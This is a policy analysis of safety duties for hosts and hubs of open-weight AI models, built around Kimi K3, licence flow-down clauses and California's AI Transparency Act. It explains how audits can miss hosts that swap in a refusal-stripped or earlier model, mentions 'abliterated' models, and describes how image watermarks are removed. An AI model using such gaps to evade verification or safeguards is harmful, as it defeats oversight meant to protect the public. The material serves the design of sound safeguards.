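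Child abuse material is again the exception. OpenRouter screens requests for it even when a customer has chosen zero data retention, and may keep flagged content for human review. It also uses a model to anonymously sort a small sample of prompts by topic for its public rankings. So OpenRouter already runs automatic checks on traffic it promises not to store, and a filter for weapons or hacking would extend this practice.

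OpenRouter sorts the providers behind it into three groups: those that do not routinely store data, those that may keep any request but only to prevent abuse, and those that keep data for other periods and may train on it. Customers can choose to use only the first group.

### Checking that a provider complies

An outside tester can check a filter by opening ordinary accounts and sending requests. With 200 harmful test requests, the tester can estimate a detection rate of around 90% to within about four percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the filter flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, the tester must send about 3,000 harmless requests and have none flagged. The tester should use new prompts each time and accounts the provider can't recognise, because otherwise the provider could tune its filter for the test.

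Test requests can't show what a provider stores or whether it investigates alarms. To check that, an auditor has to see a sample of alarms and what staff did about each one. The auditor could also test the identity checks by trying to open an account with false details.

#### Is the provider running the model it names?

A safety test of K3 does not cover a host that lists K3 but runs something else. Moonshot already checks hosts for a related reason. After noticing that its models scored much worse through some other companies' services than through its own, it released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the verifier's six tests, which cover settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, use of software tools, and coding. The settings test sends requests with forbidden values and checks that the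 host rejects them, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains.

The full set of tests took about 15 hours on 16 chips, which would cost around $720 at $3 per chip per hour. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of the results. The verifier measures accuracy, so a host with no safety filter could pass every test. But Moonshot could add a test for safety filters to the same process, and hosts have a commercial reason to rank well.

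Accuracy tests may also miss a host that swaps models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch this, and it suits open-weight models because the auditor needs a copy of the weights. The auditor sends 200 prompts and then uses the real model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

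Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The method first adjusts for this shift and then counts the replies with z above 3. A host fails if it has more of these replies than differences in settings among honest hosts would explain.

One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees, plus a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services. When a host replaced 10% of replies with a substitute model's, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The audit never caught it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

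This weakness matters for safety because the most worrying substitute for K3 would be K3 with its refusals removed. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that tests which match a service to the nearest known model can accept a derivative as the original. *API-TAIL*'s good results against cheaper models also don't show that it would catch a copy of K3 without refusals. An auditor might do better to send requests that the original refuses and see whether the host's version answers them.

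Honest hosts can also fail identity tests. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions added by a provider can change a model's text so much that it looks like a different model's. Its test, which instead used the model's choice of software tools, caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models but still wrongly flagged 7% of honest hosts that had added instructions. A host that adds safety instructions to comply with an agreement could therefore fail an identity test. It should be able to declare those instructions to the auditor, and a failed test should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

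### Objections from providers and customers

Privacy is a strong objection to logging but a much weaker one to filtering, which needs no stored record. Anthropic runs its real-time classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. Drafters should make filtering and logging separate duties, so that a hospital's lawyers can accept the first even if they reject the second. If a model is dangerous enough to need logs, storing them with the customer is the most promising compromise, though a small host would need someone else to build the software.

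Small providers will also object to the cost. At the prices in the test by Waibl and colleagues, checking 10 million requests and their answers would cost about $1,800 a day with gpt-oss-safeguard, or about $150 with Qwen3Guard if the provider processed requests in large batches. But real requests can be far longer than test prompts. At the $0.20 per million tokens that Together AI lists for Llama Guard 4, checking 10 million requests of 10,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 a day. The 196 reviewers in the earlier example would cost even more, $39 million a year at $200,000 each. A second check would reduce the number of reviewers to four and their cost to $800,000 a year, which makes the duty affordable. Small hosts could share a second check, perhaps run by a router.

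Security researchers have the best case against strict filters, because they ask the same questions as attackers and a filter has no information beyond the question. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its filters for hacking, biology and chemistry sent requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The weapons filter described by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of requests. The two rates use different units, but a broad filter that includes hacking probably interrupts far more honest work than one limited to weapons. Verified access for security companies would help established firms but do little for students or amateurs who find flaws in their spare time, so hosts should accept evidence other than employment, such as a record of reported flaws.

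A host with a large catalogue could easily send flagged requests to a weaker model, which is less harsh on the customer than refusing them. It would have to tell the customer each time, because identity tests are meant to catch hosts that swap models without disclosing it.

The hardest objection to answer is that customers will move to hosts without filters. Anthropic could impose 30-day retention because it alone could decide the terms for Fable 5, and it still expected the rule to hurt its business if rivals didn't follow. If one of K3's hosts on OpenRouter started keeping logs, OpenRouter would automatically stop sending it requests from customers who had chosen zero retention. A filter that stores nothing wouldn't have this effect. Hosts could therefore start filtering while many rivals have no duty to do so, but a logging duty should wait until the hosts with most of a model's traffic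 have accepted it.

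## Passing duties on through the model's licence

A releaser can write duties into the model's licence without waiting for hosts to sign a pledge. The licence applies from the day the weights are published and can cover companies the releaser has never dealt with.

### How a licence binds strangers

Copyright law forbids copying a protected work without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission, and the owner can make it depend on conditions. Someone who copies the work while breaking a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright, even if they never promised the owner anything.

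Suppose K3's licence said that anyone serving the model to others must filter requests and pass on the same terms, the second requirement being a flow-down clause. A fine-tuner in Berlin downloads K3, trains it on legal texts and uploads the result with the licence attached. A host in Texas then downloads that version. The host has had no contact with Moonshot, but its permission to copy the weights still depends on filtering. It learns of this duty from the licence that the flow-down clause required the fine-tuner to pass on.

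US law separates conditions of this kind from covenants, which are promises whose breach is only a breach of contract. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites a 2008 ruling that the terms of an open-source software licence were enforceable copyright conditions. It also cites a 2010 ruling that limits this by holding that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to control copying. A duty to filter requests might fail that test because it concerns what a host does with the model after copying it.

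A more basic problem is that copyright may not protect weights at all. Copyright requires a human author, and an automatic training process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley add that even if a court found a human author, it would probably treat the weights as a functional object outside copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers protection unlikely, though it notes that there is no settled precedent.

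Without copyright, the releaser has to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted it. Clicking "agree" on a gated page probably counts as acceptance, but getting the files from another user's ungated copy probably doesn't. The Texan host might avoid being bound in the same way.

The releaser also needs to know who broke the terms, and an ungated download doesn't identify the downloader. Even if the releaser knows, it must be willing to sue. Most releasers publish weights because they want people to use them, and a lawsuit over a missing filter would cost money, earn little and alarm other customers.

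Many releasers have given up this option anyway. *Current Model Cards* found that 307 of the top 500 models (61.4%) had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. A releaser can choose stricter terms for its next model, but it generally can't withdraw an irrevocable licence from people who already have the previous model.

### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

K3's licence of 27 July 2026 shows how much a releaser can ask of hosts. Moonshot AI grants everyone the right to use, change, sell and sublicense the model, subject to a few conditions. The most important condition covers "Model as a Service" businesses, which give others access to a language model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any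 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose.

The table applies this to six cases.

| Company | Needs a separate agreement? |
|---|---|
| Host with $50 million in group revenue that sells access to K3 | Yes |
| Host with $5 million in group revenue that sells access to K3 | No |
| Large cloud that sells access to other models and puts K3 in its own shopping app | Yes |
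| Large cloud that lists K3 while a partner certified by Moonshot runs it | No |
| Router that only relays requests to other companies' models | No |
| Retailer with no model business that uses K3 in its customer service app | No |

In the third case, Amazon would need Moonshot's agreement to build K3 into a product even if it never sold K3 itself, because the clause depends on whether the group sells access to any language model. In the fourth, Microsoft's position depends on whether Moonshot has certified Fireworks. The retailer may instead have to display the model's name prominently. As under the K2 licence, this duty applies to a product with enough users or revenue, unless the company gets the model from Moonshot or a certified partner.

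The $20 million threshold applies to revenue, not profit, and K3 is so expensive to run that few serious hosts will stay below it for long. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms reselling models already exceed it.

Seven providers still offered K3 on OpenRouter at release, and most charged Moonshot's price, which Willison gives as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One user in the discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3 blamed the matching prices on hosts needing Moonshot's permission. That could be right, particularly if the agreements give Moonshot a share of the revenue, as *Interconnected* expects. But hosts might also copy the developer's price because it is the obvious starting point, and some of the seven may have been small enough not to need an agreement.

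Large hosts will evidently sign a contract with a releaser to get a model their customers want. It is less clear whether they would sign one that required filters and audits, because Moonshot wrote the clause to earn money. The licence's only general rule about use is that licensees obey applicable laws and regulations. Exempting small hosts also makes sense only if the aim is revenue. A host with $5 million in sales would pay Moonshot very little, but it could serve many requests from people whom stricter hosts had banned.

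A separate agreement between a releaser and a host can impose duties that the public licence lacks. Databricks forbids customers to use the Kimi models or their outputs to build competing products. K3's licence contains no such ban, so Databricks may have accepted it in a deal with Moonshot and passed it on to customers, although Databricks' terms don't say so. A releaser could use a similar agreement to pass on a ban on hacking or weapons work.

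### Use restrictions in the Llama and Gemma licences

Meta and Google have both tried to control what people do with open weights. The table compares the licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, with Google's 2025 terms for Gemma 3.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A separate policy bans, among other things, weapons, malware and child exploitation | A separate policy bans dangerous, illegal and malicious activities |
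| Removing safeguards | Banned | Banned |
| Duty when passing on the model | Include a copy of the licence | Put the use restrictions into one's own contract with the recipient, as an enforceable term |
| Selling hosted access | Covered as a product or service that uses the model | Counts as distribution, so the same duty applies |
| Separate permission | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release | Not required |
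| Response to a breach | Meta can end the licence, and the user must delete the model | Google can end the licence and restrict use "remotely or otherwise" |

Gemma's flow-down clause is better for safety than Llama's because it requires each company to make a new contract with its own customer. That contract doesn't depend on copyright, and the company already knows who the customer is and can cut off their access. Llama's clause gives the next recipient a copy of Meta's agreement, which may bind them only if they accepted it or if copyright protects the weights. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, uses a clause like Llama's. Anyone who distributes its model, or a product or service that uses it, must provide a copy of the agreement with the model materials and display "Built with MiniMax AI".

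There is little sign that Meta or Google enforced the restrictions, and neither appears to have sued anyone for breaking them. In 2024, it emerged that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this breached its policy, but it had no practical way to stop them. Users have also published versions of Llama and Gemma on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the title, a term for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Google can exercise its power to restrict use remotely on a service it runs, but not on copies of Gemma stored on other people's computers.

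Google dropped the restrictions in the next generation, releasing Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no rules about harmful use. A safety licence is a commercial disadvantage because a company choosing between similar models will often prefer the one its lawyers can approve quickly.

### A safety clause and three recipients

K3's licence gets large hosts to sign but says almost nothing about misuse. Gemma's old terms restricted misuse but didn't require anyone to sign. The following draft combines them:

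> 1. The licensee has permission to copy the weights, or a derivative model, onto computers that serve third parties, but only while it checks requests and outputs with safeguards that meet the published test standard for this model.
> 2. Before serving third parties, the licensee gives its legal name and a contact address to the safety body named in this licence. If its group sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, the licensee also signs a hosting agreement that provides for yearly audits and incident reports.
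> 3. A licensee that passes on the weights or a derivative includes this licence unchanged and gets the recipient to accept it. A licensee that sells access forbids its customers by contract to evade the safeguards.
> 4. If a licensee breaks these terms and does not correct the breach within 14 days of notice, its permission ends. The releaser and the safety body may each enforce these terms.

The first clause ties filtering to copying, which gives the releaser its best chance of meeting the test in the 2010 ruling. A court could still decide that the connection is artificial. The fourth clause includes a safety body because a releaser may not want to sue its own customers. Many legal systems let a contract give enforcement rights to a named third party. But in the United States, only the owner or exclusive licensee of a copyright can sue for infringement, so the body would normally have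 only a contract claim.

Fireworks, a large provider, would have to sign the hosting agreement, which binds it whether or not copyright protects the weights. It has a known address, money to pay damages and customers who would notice a dispute. Moonshot would seldom need to go to court, because it could refuse Fireworks permission to host the next model. The main danger is that Moonshot would overlook breaches by a host that brings in a lot of revenue, so the audit reports should also go to the safety body.

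A small provider with $5 million in revenue has to filter and register but doesn't sign anything. If it clicked to accept the licence before downloading the weights, the developer has a fairly good contract claim against it. If it took them from an ungated copy, the claim depends on copyright. Either way, a lawsuit could easily cost more than it recovers, especially if the provider is abroad.

Checking this host with test requests is much cheaper than suing it. If the filter failed, the safety body could ask OpenRouter to stop sending the host traffic and Hugging Face to block its account. Neither step requires a court, but both companies would need to have already agreed to act on such notices. Small hosts would also need a cheap way to comply, such as a classifier supplied with the weights.

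**An anonymous user** downloads a derivative from an account that left out the licence, then runs it on rented chips for their own use. They haven't accepted any terms, and the first clause wouldn't apply to them even if they had, since they aren't serving anyone else. Moonshot could rewrite the clause to ban harmful use by everyone, as Llama's policy does, but it still wouldn't know whom to sue. The best it could do is act against the uploader, if it can find them.

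The draft would therefore add least for small models, where the anonymous user is the typical case.

### How conditions get lost

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its more than one million daily users. Cursor didn't mention that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports that an independent developer discovered the base model within hours from the responses of Cursor's API. One of Cursor's founders admitted that not naming the base model was a mistake.

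K2.5 was released under Moonshot's modified version of the MIT licence, as Willison notes, and had a display rule similar to K3's. The rule applied above either 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor was probably far below the user threshold, but a company valued at nearly $50 billion could well have passed the revenue threshold. Moonshot didn't accuse Cursor of a breach and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership", so the two companies may have had terms that replaced the display rule.

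The most important fact in the case for flow-down clauses is that Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks. Software licences usually come in the same package as the code. Yuskeselieva points out that an inference provider's customer never receives a package, so the licence stays with the weights on the provider's machines. The provider knows the terms but has no routine way of passing them on. Cursor's users were another step away from the licence, and most did not know which model was writing their code.

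K3's licence would now excuse a company in Cursor's position, because the display rule doesn't apply to anyone who gets the model from a certified partner. The same exemption can make sense for a safety duty if the certified host filters every request, but it would be a mistake for a duty that only the app could carry out, such as giving each user a permanent code.

Terms also disappear when people do handle the files. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a permissive licence. Legally, that doesn't free the next user from those clauses, because developers can't give away rights they don't have. But the next user sees a permissive licence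 and has no reason to look further. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the model's original releaser may have no claim against that user, who never accepted the original terms.

Permissive licences have the same problem, although they require little more than including a copy of the licence and the copyright notice. A later audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Yuskeselieva reports that 95.8% of the models labelled as permissive lacked the licence text. Even when a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. If developers so often fail to meet such an easy condition, they will probably do worse with one that requires them to run a filter.

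Much of this seems to be carelessness encouraged by Hugging Face's design. The site asks uploaders to choose a licence label for the model's page, while GitHub users usually put a licence file with the code. Yuskeselieva cites another audit in which 74.2% of applications on GitHub complied, compared with single-digit percentages on Hugging Face. Similarly, *Current Model Cards* found that the pages for Alibaba's Qwen models don't refer to Qwen's usage policy.

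A hub could fix part of this with little effort. When an uploader names a parent model, Hugging Face could copy the parent's licence file into the new model's folder and reject a licence label that contradicts it. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications. An uploader could still evade such a check by hiding the parent, and detecting that would require evidence from the weights. For hosted models, a provider could return the model's name and a link to its terms with each response.

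### What a hosting contract lets governments do

K3's licence also changes what a government can do about a foreign model. Before K3, an American host could download Moonshot's weights and sell access without any agreement with the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might not let the government ban this, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of "information" (Interconnected). A signed hosting agreement looks much more like an ordinary business transaction, which the government has several ways to control.

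US export rules don't apply to software that is already widely disseminated, and sanctions law similarly exempts existing "informational materials", according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Both exemptions protect free access to information under the First Amendment. The AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived export regulation from 2025, explicitly excluded open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It remains unclear whether weights count as protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections in case they do.

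In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Khawam opens with a closed model, where the chokepoint is obvious. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A similar order to Moonshot wouldn't affect copies of its open-weight model K3 that people already have. An order to K3's American hosts could stop them from serving it, and hosts that had already verified their customers might not need to cut off everyone.

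Computing capacity is another possible chokepoint. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a US licence to provide "significant" computing on controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This could limit how much of K3's traffic moves to Chinese hosts outside an agreement. But the rule concerns who uses the chips, and doesn't require a host that qualifies to filter anything.

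Hosting contracts give the US government more precise options. Under a little-used regulation, the ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers the transactions a national security risk. It can also allow a transaction on conditions, which could include requiring the host to filter requests and accept audits. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered a similar approach, an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped that plan, along with proposals to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have required licences to deal with them.

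Sanctions would be a much worse tool for safety. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government threatened to sanction Moonshot, which it accused of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable to create K3. If the government imposed sanctions, American hosts could no longer lawfully keep their agreements with Moonshot, and any safety duties in those agreements would end too. Careful hosts would stop offering K3, but others might run it without permission, knowing that a sanctioned company would struggle to sue them.

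The threat alone could weaken the licence route, because Moonshot chose to require hosting agreements and could release its next model under a plain MIT licence if they exposed it to too much legal risk. A government that wants safeguards on Chinese open-weight models would do better to promise that hosts can keep their contracts if they meet a published standard. Even then, the ICTS rule would not apply to American models such as Amazon Ergo, so their hosts would have no duty to filter unless the releaser or a legislature imposed one.

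## Turning a hub's duty into law: California's rule for hosting platforms

Unlike a pledge or a licence, a statute can bind a hub that hasn't agreed to it, and California now has one that applies specifically to hubs. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers AI models for download may not knowingly offer a model that doesn't put the required hidden label in its images, video or audio. The rule is meant to help people recognise fakes and doesn't cover hacking or weapons. But few laws anywhere put a duty specifically on model hubs, and a law about dangerous abilities would raise many of the same drafting questions.

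### How three bills built the rule

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) began as SB 942, which applied to anyone who produced a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to provide a free tool for detecting their systems' output, offer users a visible label, and put a hidden label (a "latent disclosure") in images, video and audio.

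AB 853, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, moved the start date from January to August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms, camera makers and model hubs. The hub's duty is a single sentence in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025).

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once. The bill removed the million-user threshold, dropped the visible label and rewrote the rules for licensees, but left the hub's duty unchanged (CalMatters, 2026). AB 2713, enacted the same day, changed only the duties of large online platforms, according to its text on CalMatters.

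The hidden label must give the maker's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also work with widely recognised industry standards, which probably means Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, calls Content Credentials the dominant technology for this purpose.

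### The hosting clause, phrase by phrase

The clause the California Legislature enacted forbids hosting platforms to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that "does not place disclosures" as the Act requires. Almost every part of that rule needs interpretation.

A "hosting platform" is a website or application that offers a system's source code or weights for download. There is no minimum size, so a university's mirror site counts as well as Hugging Face. An inference provider that sells only outputs doesn't count. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) analysed a mid-2025 version that would have covered any website that makes a system available for use, including Featherless and Together AI, even if the site didn't know that labels were missing. Under the enacted law, a host that runs someone else's image model has no duty unless a court decides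 that the host "produces" a system of its own by turning the model into a service.

The definition is also missing some words. It refers to the weights of "a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state", which could mean systems made by Californians or downloads made by them. The law firm O'Melveny leaves residents out of its summary, while a summary on LexBlog repeats the ambiguity. The best clue is the mid-2025 version, which covered systems available "for use by a resident of the state". The drafters probably dropped a few words by accident when they replaced use with downloads. If so, the duty applies to a hub in Paris or Beijing whenever Californians can download from it. SB 1000 repeated the faulty sentence, so a foreign hub could still argue that the duty doesn't apply to it.

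The Act doesn't define "knowingly". A hub presumably has to know that a particular model leaves out the labels, but it probably doesn't have to know that this is illegal. It is harder to say whether a company "knows" something only its scanning software has detected, or something it deliberately avoided finding out.

A court would almost certainly read "does not place disclosures" as covering only systems that leave out a label the Act requires, and the Act requires labels only on images, video and audio. Read literally, the clause would ban every language model, since the Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text and no language model places labels. Under the narrower reading, the abliterated GLM-5.3 models on Hugging Face are outside the clause, however useful they are to hackers.

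The word "system" also causes a practical problem. An image model's weights usually don't label the picture; separate software does that when it saves the file. In the original release of the image model Stable Diffusion, users could disable the hidden watermark by deleting a line of code. To judge an upload, a hub therefore has to examine the weights and the accompanying software together. LoRAs, the add-on files used for most sexual deepfakes, can't generate a picture on their own, so a hub could argue that a LoRA isn't a "system" at all. If that were right, the clause would not cover many of the most harmful files.

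Industry groups anticipated some of these problems. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records that TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association called the new duties for platforms and hubs overly broad and unclear. They also complained that the bill didn't settle who is liable when someone modifies content downstream.

### What the missing threshold changes for hubs

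The hosting clause depends on the duty of the model's maker, so extending that duty to more makers also extends the clause to more models. The Build, a software blog, estimated that the Act covered "maybe a dozen companies" with the million-user threshold. A hub could have kept a list of their models and checked each one by hand. Without the threshold, anyone who publishes an image model that Californians can download has to include the labels, and a hub has to consider every such model.

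This was partly deliberate. According to a Senate analysis on CalMatters, the change ensures that the duty also falls on people who download and modify open-source systems, but the analysis doesn't discuss the effect on hubs. The clause forbids making a model available as well as accepting it, so it will also apply to files that have been on a hub for years.

The computing needed to test them would cost little. Suppose that 5% (an invented figure) of the 3 million models on Hugging Face generate images, video or audio, and that each test takes one minute on a chip that costs $3 an hour. Testing all 150,000 models would take 2,500 hours and cost $7,500. Getting them all to run would cost far more, because their uploaders use different software and some don't include instructions.

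The main drawback for the hub is that it could no longer claim ignorance of the violations it found. If 100,000 of those models placed no label, it would now know about 100,000 violations. The Act does not protect a hub that searches for violations or give it time to act on what it finds. A lawyer might therefore advise Hugging Face not to test anything, even though a safety law should encourage testing.

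The Build predicts that hubs will respond with automatic filters, by blocking Californians, or by making uploaders declare that their models comply. Requiring a declaration is the easiest option and would remind honest uploaders of the rule, but a hub that received a false one would not know that the model broke the rule. With less than a month to go, neither Hugging Face nor GitHub appears to have announced how it will comply.

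### One fine-tune from an unknown uploader

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 an anonymous account uploads a model that generates portraits to Hugging Face. The uploader made it by fine-tuning an open image model. The original model's software adds Content Credentials to every picture, but the uploader has replaced it with a version that doesn't.

The uploader is now a "covered provider", the Act's term for the maker of a system, and must give the public a label with the provider's name on it. It is unclear whether a username would count. Either way, California can't easily fine someone it can't identify, so the hub is the only party it can realistically enforce the law against.

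On the day of the upload, Hugging Face has the files, a description and an account name. Nobody there has run the model, so the company doesn't know that the labels are missing. If the description advertises "no watermark", a prosecutor could argue that the company had the information on its own website, but that is weak evidence of knowledge if no employee has read the description.

A week later, someone complains. A bare claim that the model is illegal probably wouldn't give Hugging Face knowledge. A complaint that includes a prompt, the resulting picture and a failed check for credentials is much harder to ignore, since an employee could repeat the test in a few minutes. Once an employee has done so, the company has knowledge, and it can disable the model, block downloads from California or ask the uploader to restore the original software. The Act sets no deadline, so a cautious hub would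 disable the model first and then contact the uploader.

#### What "technically feasible" means for open weights

Hugging Face or the uploader might reply that the label was never required. The Act requires makers to include a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent that this is technically feasible. The Build points out that anyone with the weights can remove a watermarking step in an afternoon or train the watermark away. It concludes that either the feasibility exception excuses open-weight models entirely, or publishing them in California is illegal.

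A more natural reading falls between these two. "To the extent" suggests a matter of degree, so a maker should meet as many of the requirements as it can. Nobody can make a label permanent in a model that users control, but an uploader can easily supply software that adds one by default. On this reading, the original model complies, but the portrait model doesn't because its uploader removed a label that was plainly feasible.

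The earlier law attached the exception to particular requirements, including permanence. SB 1000 moved it to the front, where it qualifies the whole duty. A maker could cite this change to argue that no label is feasible unless it is also hard to remove. Until a court or the attorney general settles this, a hub can't be sure which image models are lawful.

These labels also have limited value against someone who intends to deceive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) notes that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing software can strip watermarks fairly easily. People can also pass a genuine photograph through an AI system to get it marked as fake. If Hugging Face got every image model to comply, most pictures from honest users would carry a label, but someone making nude images of a classmate could still remove it.

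### What a breach would cost

The Act sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it and recover legal costs if they win. A person shown in a fake can't sue under the Act.

Under AB 853, daily penalties apply to covered providers, large online platforms and capture device manufacturers. Hosting platforms aren't on that list, and SB 1000 didn't add them. Summaries of the law differ on this point. TechInformed lists the three parties correctly, while The Build describes each day as counting separately without distinguishing between parties. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives only the $5,000 figure.

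A large hub could still face daily penalties. A "large online platform" includes a file-sharing platform that distributes other people's content and has more than 2 million monthly users. Hugging Face has far more users than that in total and stores many images and audio files in its datasets, so it may well qualify. The daily rule applies when such a platform "is in violation of this chapter", and the hosting clause is part of the chapter. A prosecutor could therefore argue that Hugging Face would owe a new penalty for each day it broke the hosting clause, although a small hub wouldn't. Hugging Face would answer that the legislature deliberately left hosting platforms off the daily rule's list.

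The Act also doesn't define what counts as a single violation. The table assumes that the portrait model stays up for 30 days after the hub learns about it and that users download it 400 times in that period.

| How a court counts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One violation for the model | $5,000 |
| One for each day | $150,000 |
| One for each download | $2 million |

The lowest figure is the most likely for a small hub, and it is less than a lawyer would charge for an opinion on the clause. For a hub with thousands of known violations, even the lowest count adds up to millions of dollars.

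### When a licensee removes the labels

The Act has a separate procedure for makers who license their systems to others. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the version that SB 1000 introduced:

1. The maker tells each licensee about its duties when granting the licence.
2. If the maker learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to act. It can end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
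3. A licensee that receives a notice has to fix the system, or stop using it and making it available. It has 96 hours to tell the maker which it has done.
4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the maker informs the attorney general.

The whole process can take seven days from the maker's discovery to the licensee's deadline. The maker has no duty to monitor licensees or investigate what they do. Without that rule, a company that released an image model would have to track thousands of fine-tunes. The rule covers only makers, so a hub has to rely on the word "knowingly" for similar protection.

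The procedure would work fairly well for a company that licenses an image model for its app, but it works badly for the portrait model. An account with no real name may not count as "identifiable", in which case the original developer doesn't have to do anything. If it does count, the developer could send a message through the hub, wait 96 hours and then report a username to the attorney general. Nobody has to tell the hub, although it is the party best able to stop the downloads. Sending the hub a copy of the notice would fix this and also establish when the hub found out.

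### The dispute over irrevocable licences

Under SB 942's harsher procedure, makers had to put the labelling duty in their contracts and revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed the labels. SB 1000's June draft kept this approach and required makers to end the licensee's permission within 72 hours.

On 23 June 2026, GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting. Open-source licences are normally perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on one another's work without fear of losing permission. A maker who had used such a licence couldn't obey an order to revoke it. The coalition argued that revocation was also unnecessary, because the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed following an EU code of practice under which it is enough to tell downstream users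 about good practice in the documentation.

In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software licences. Kühn argues that the widely used AI systems aren't open source, and that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, which could include California's. Kühn also argues that the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay open, already ends automatically when someone breaks its conditions.

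The point about the GPL is correct but doesn't help much, since few AI developers use it. Adding terms to a permissive licence would work for a new model, but not for copies that people already hold under the old terms. Kühn also writes that GitHub couldn't name any system that the law would obstruct. Black Forest Labs' image model FLUX.1 [schnell] looks like one. Its Apache 2.0 licence describes the copyright permission as irrevocable and has no exception for breaking a labelling law.

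WITNESS sided with Kühn and, in a letter of 17 August, asked the legislature to keep the termination rule, arguing that nothing else could stop a licensee who had removed the labels. That overstates the case, because with the threshold gone, a licensee who publishes a modified system is directly responsible for the labels. From January, the state can also act against a hub that knowingly distributes that system.

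Four days after that letter, the legislature largely accepted the coalition's objection. The final text doesn't require any particular licence terms, and a maker can send a notice instead of ending the licence, so Black Forest Labs can keep using Apache 2.0. State law may still require a licensee to stop distributing a model that its licence allows it to distribute, since an open-source licence doesn't override the law. The final text is stricter than the coalition's proposal because the maker has to respond to known breaches and may have to report them.

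Two of the four companies in the coalition run hubs, yet GitHub's announcement doesn't mention the hosting clause. By removing the threshold, the bill may have created more work for those two companies as hosts than it saved them on licences.

### How other laws treat hosts

Most hosting laws are based on the idea that a website can't check everything its users upload. They differ mainly in what happens once the host learns of a problem.

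| Rule | When a hub has to act | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| California's hosting clause | When it knows a model leaves out required labels | $5,000 per violation |
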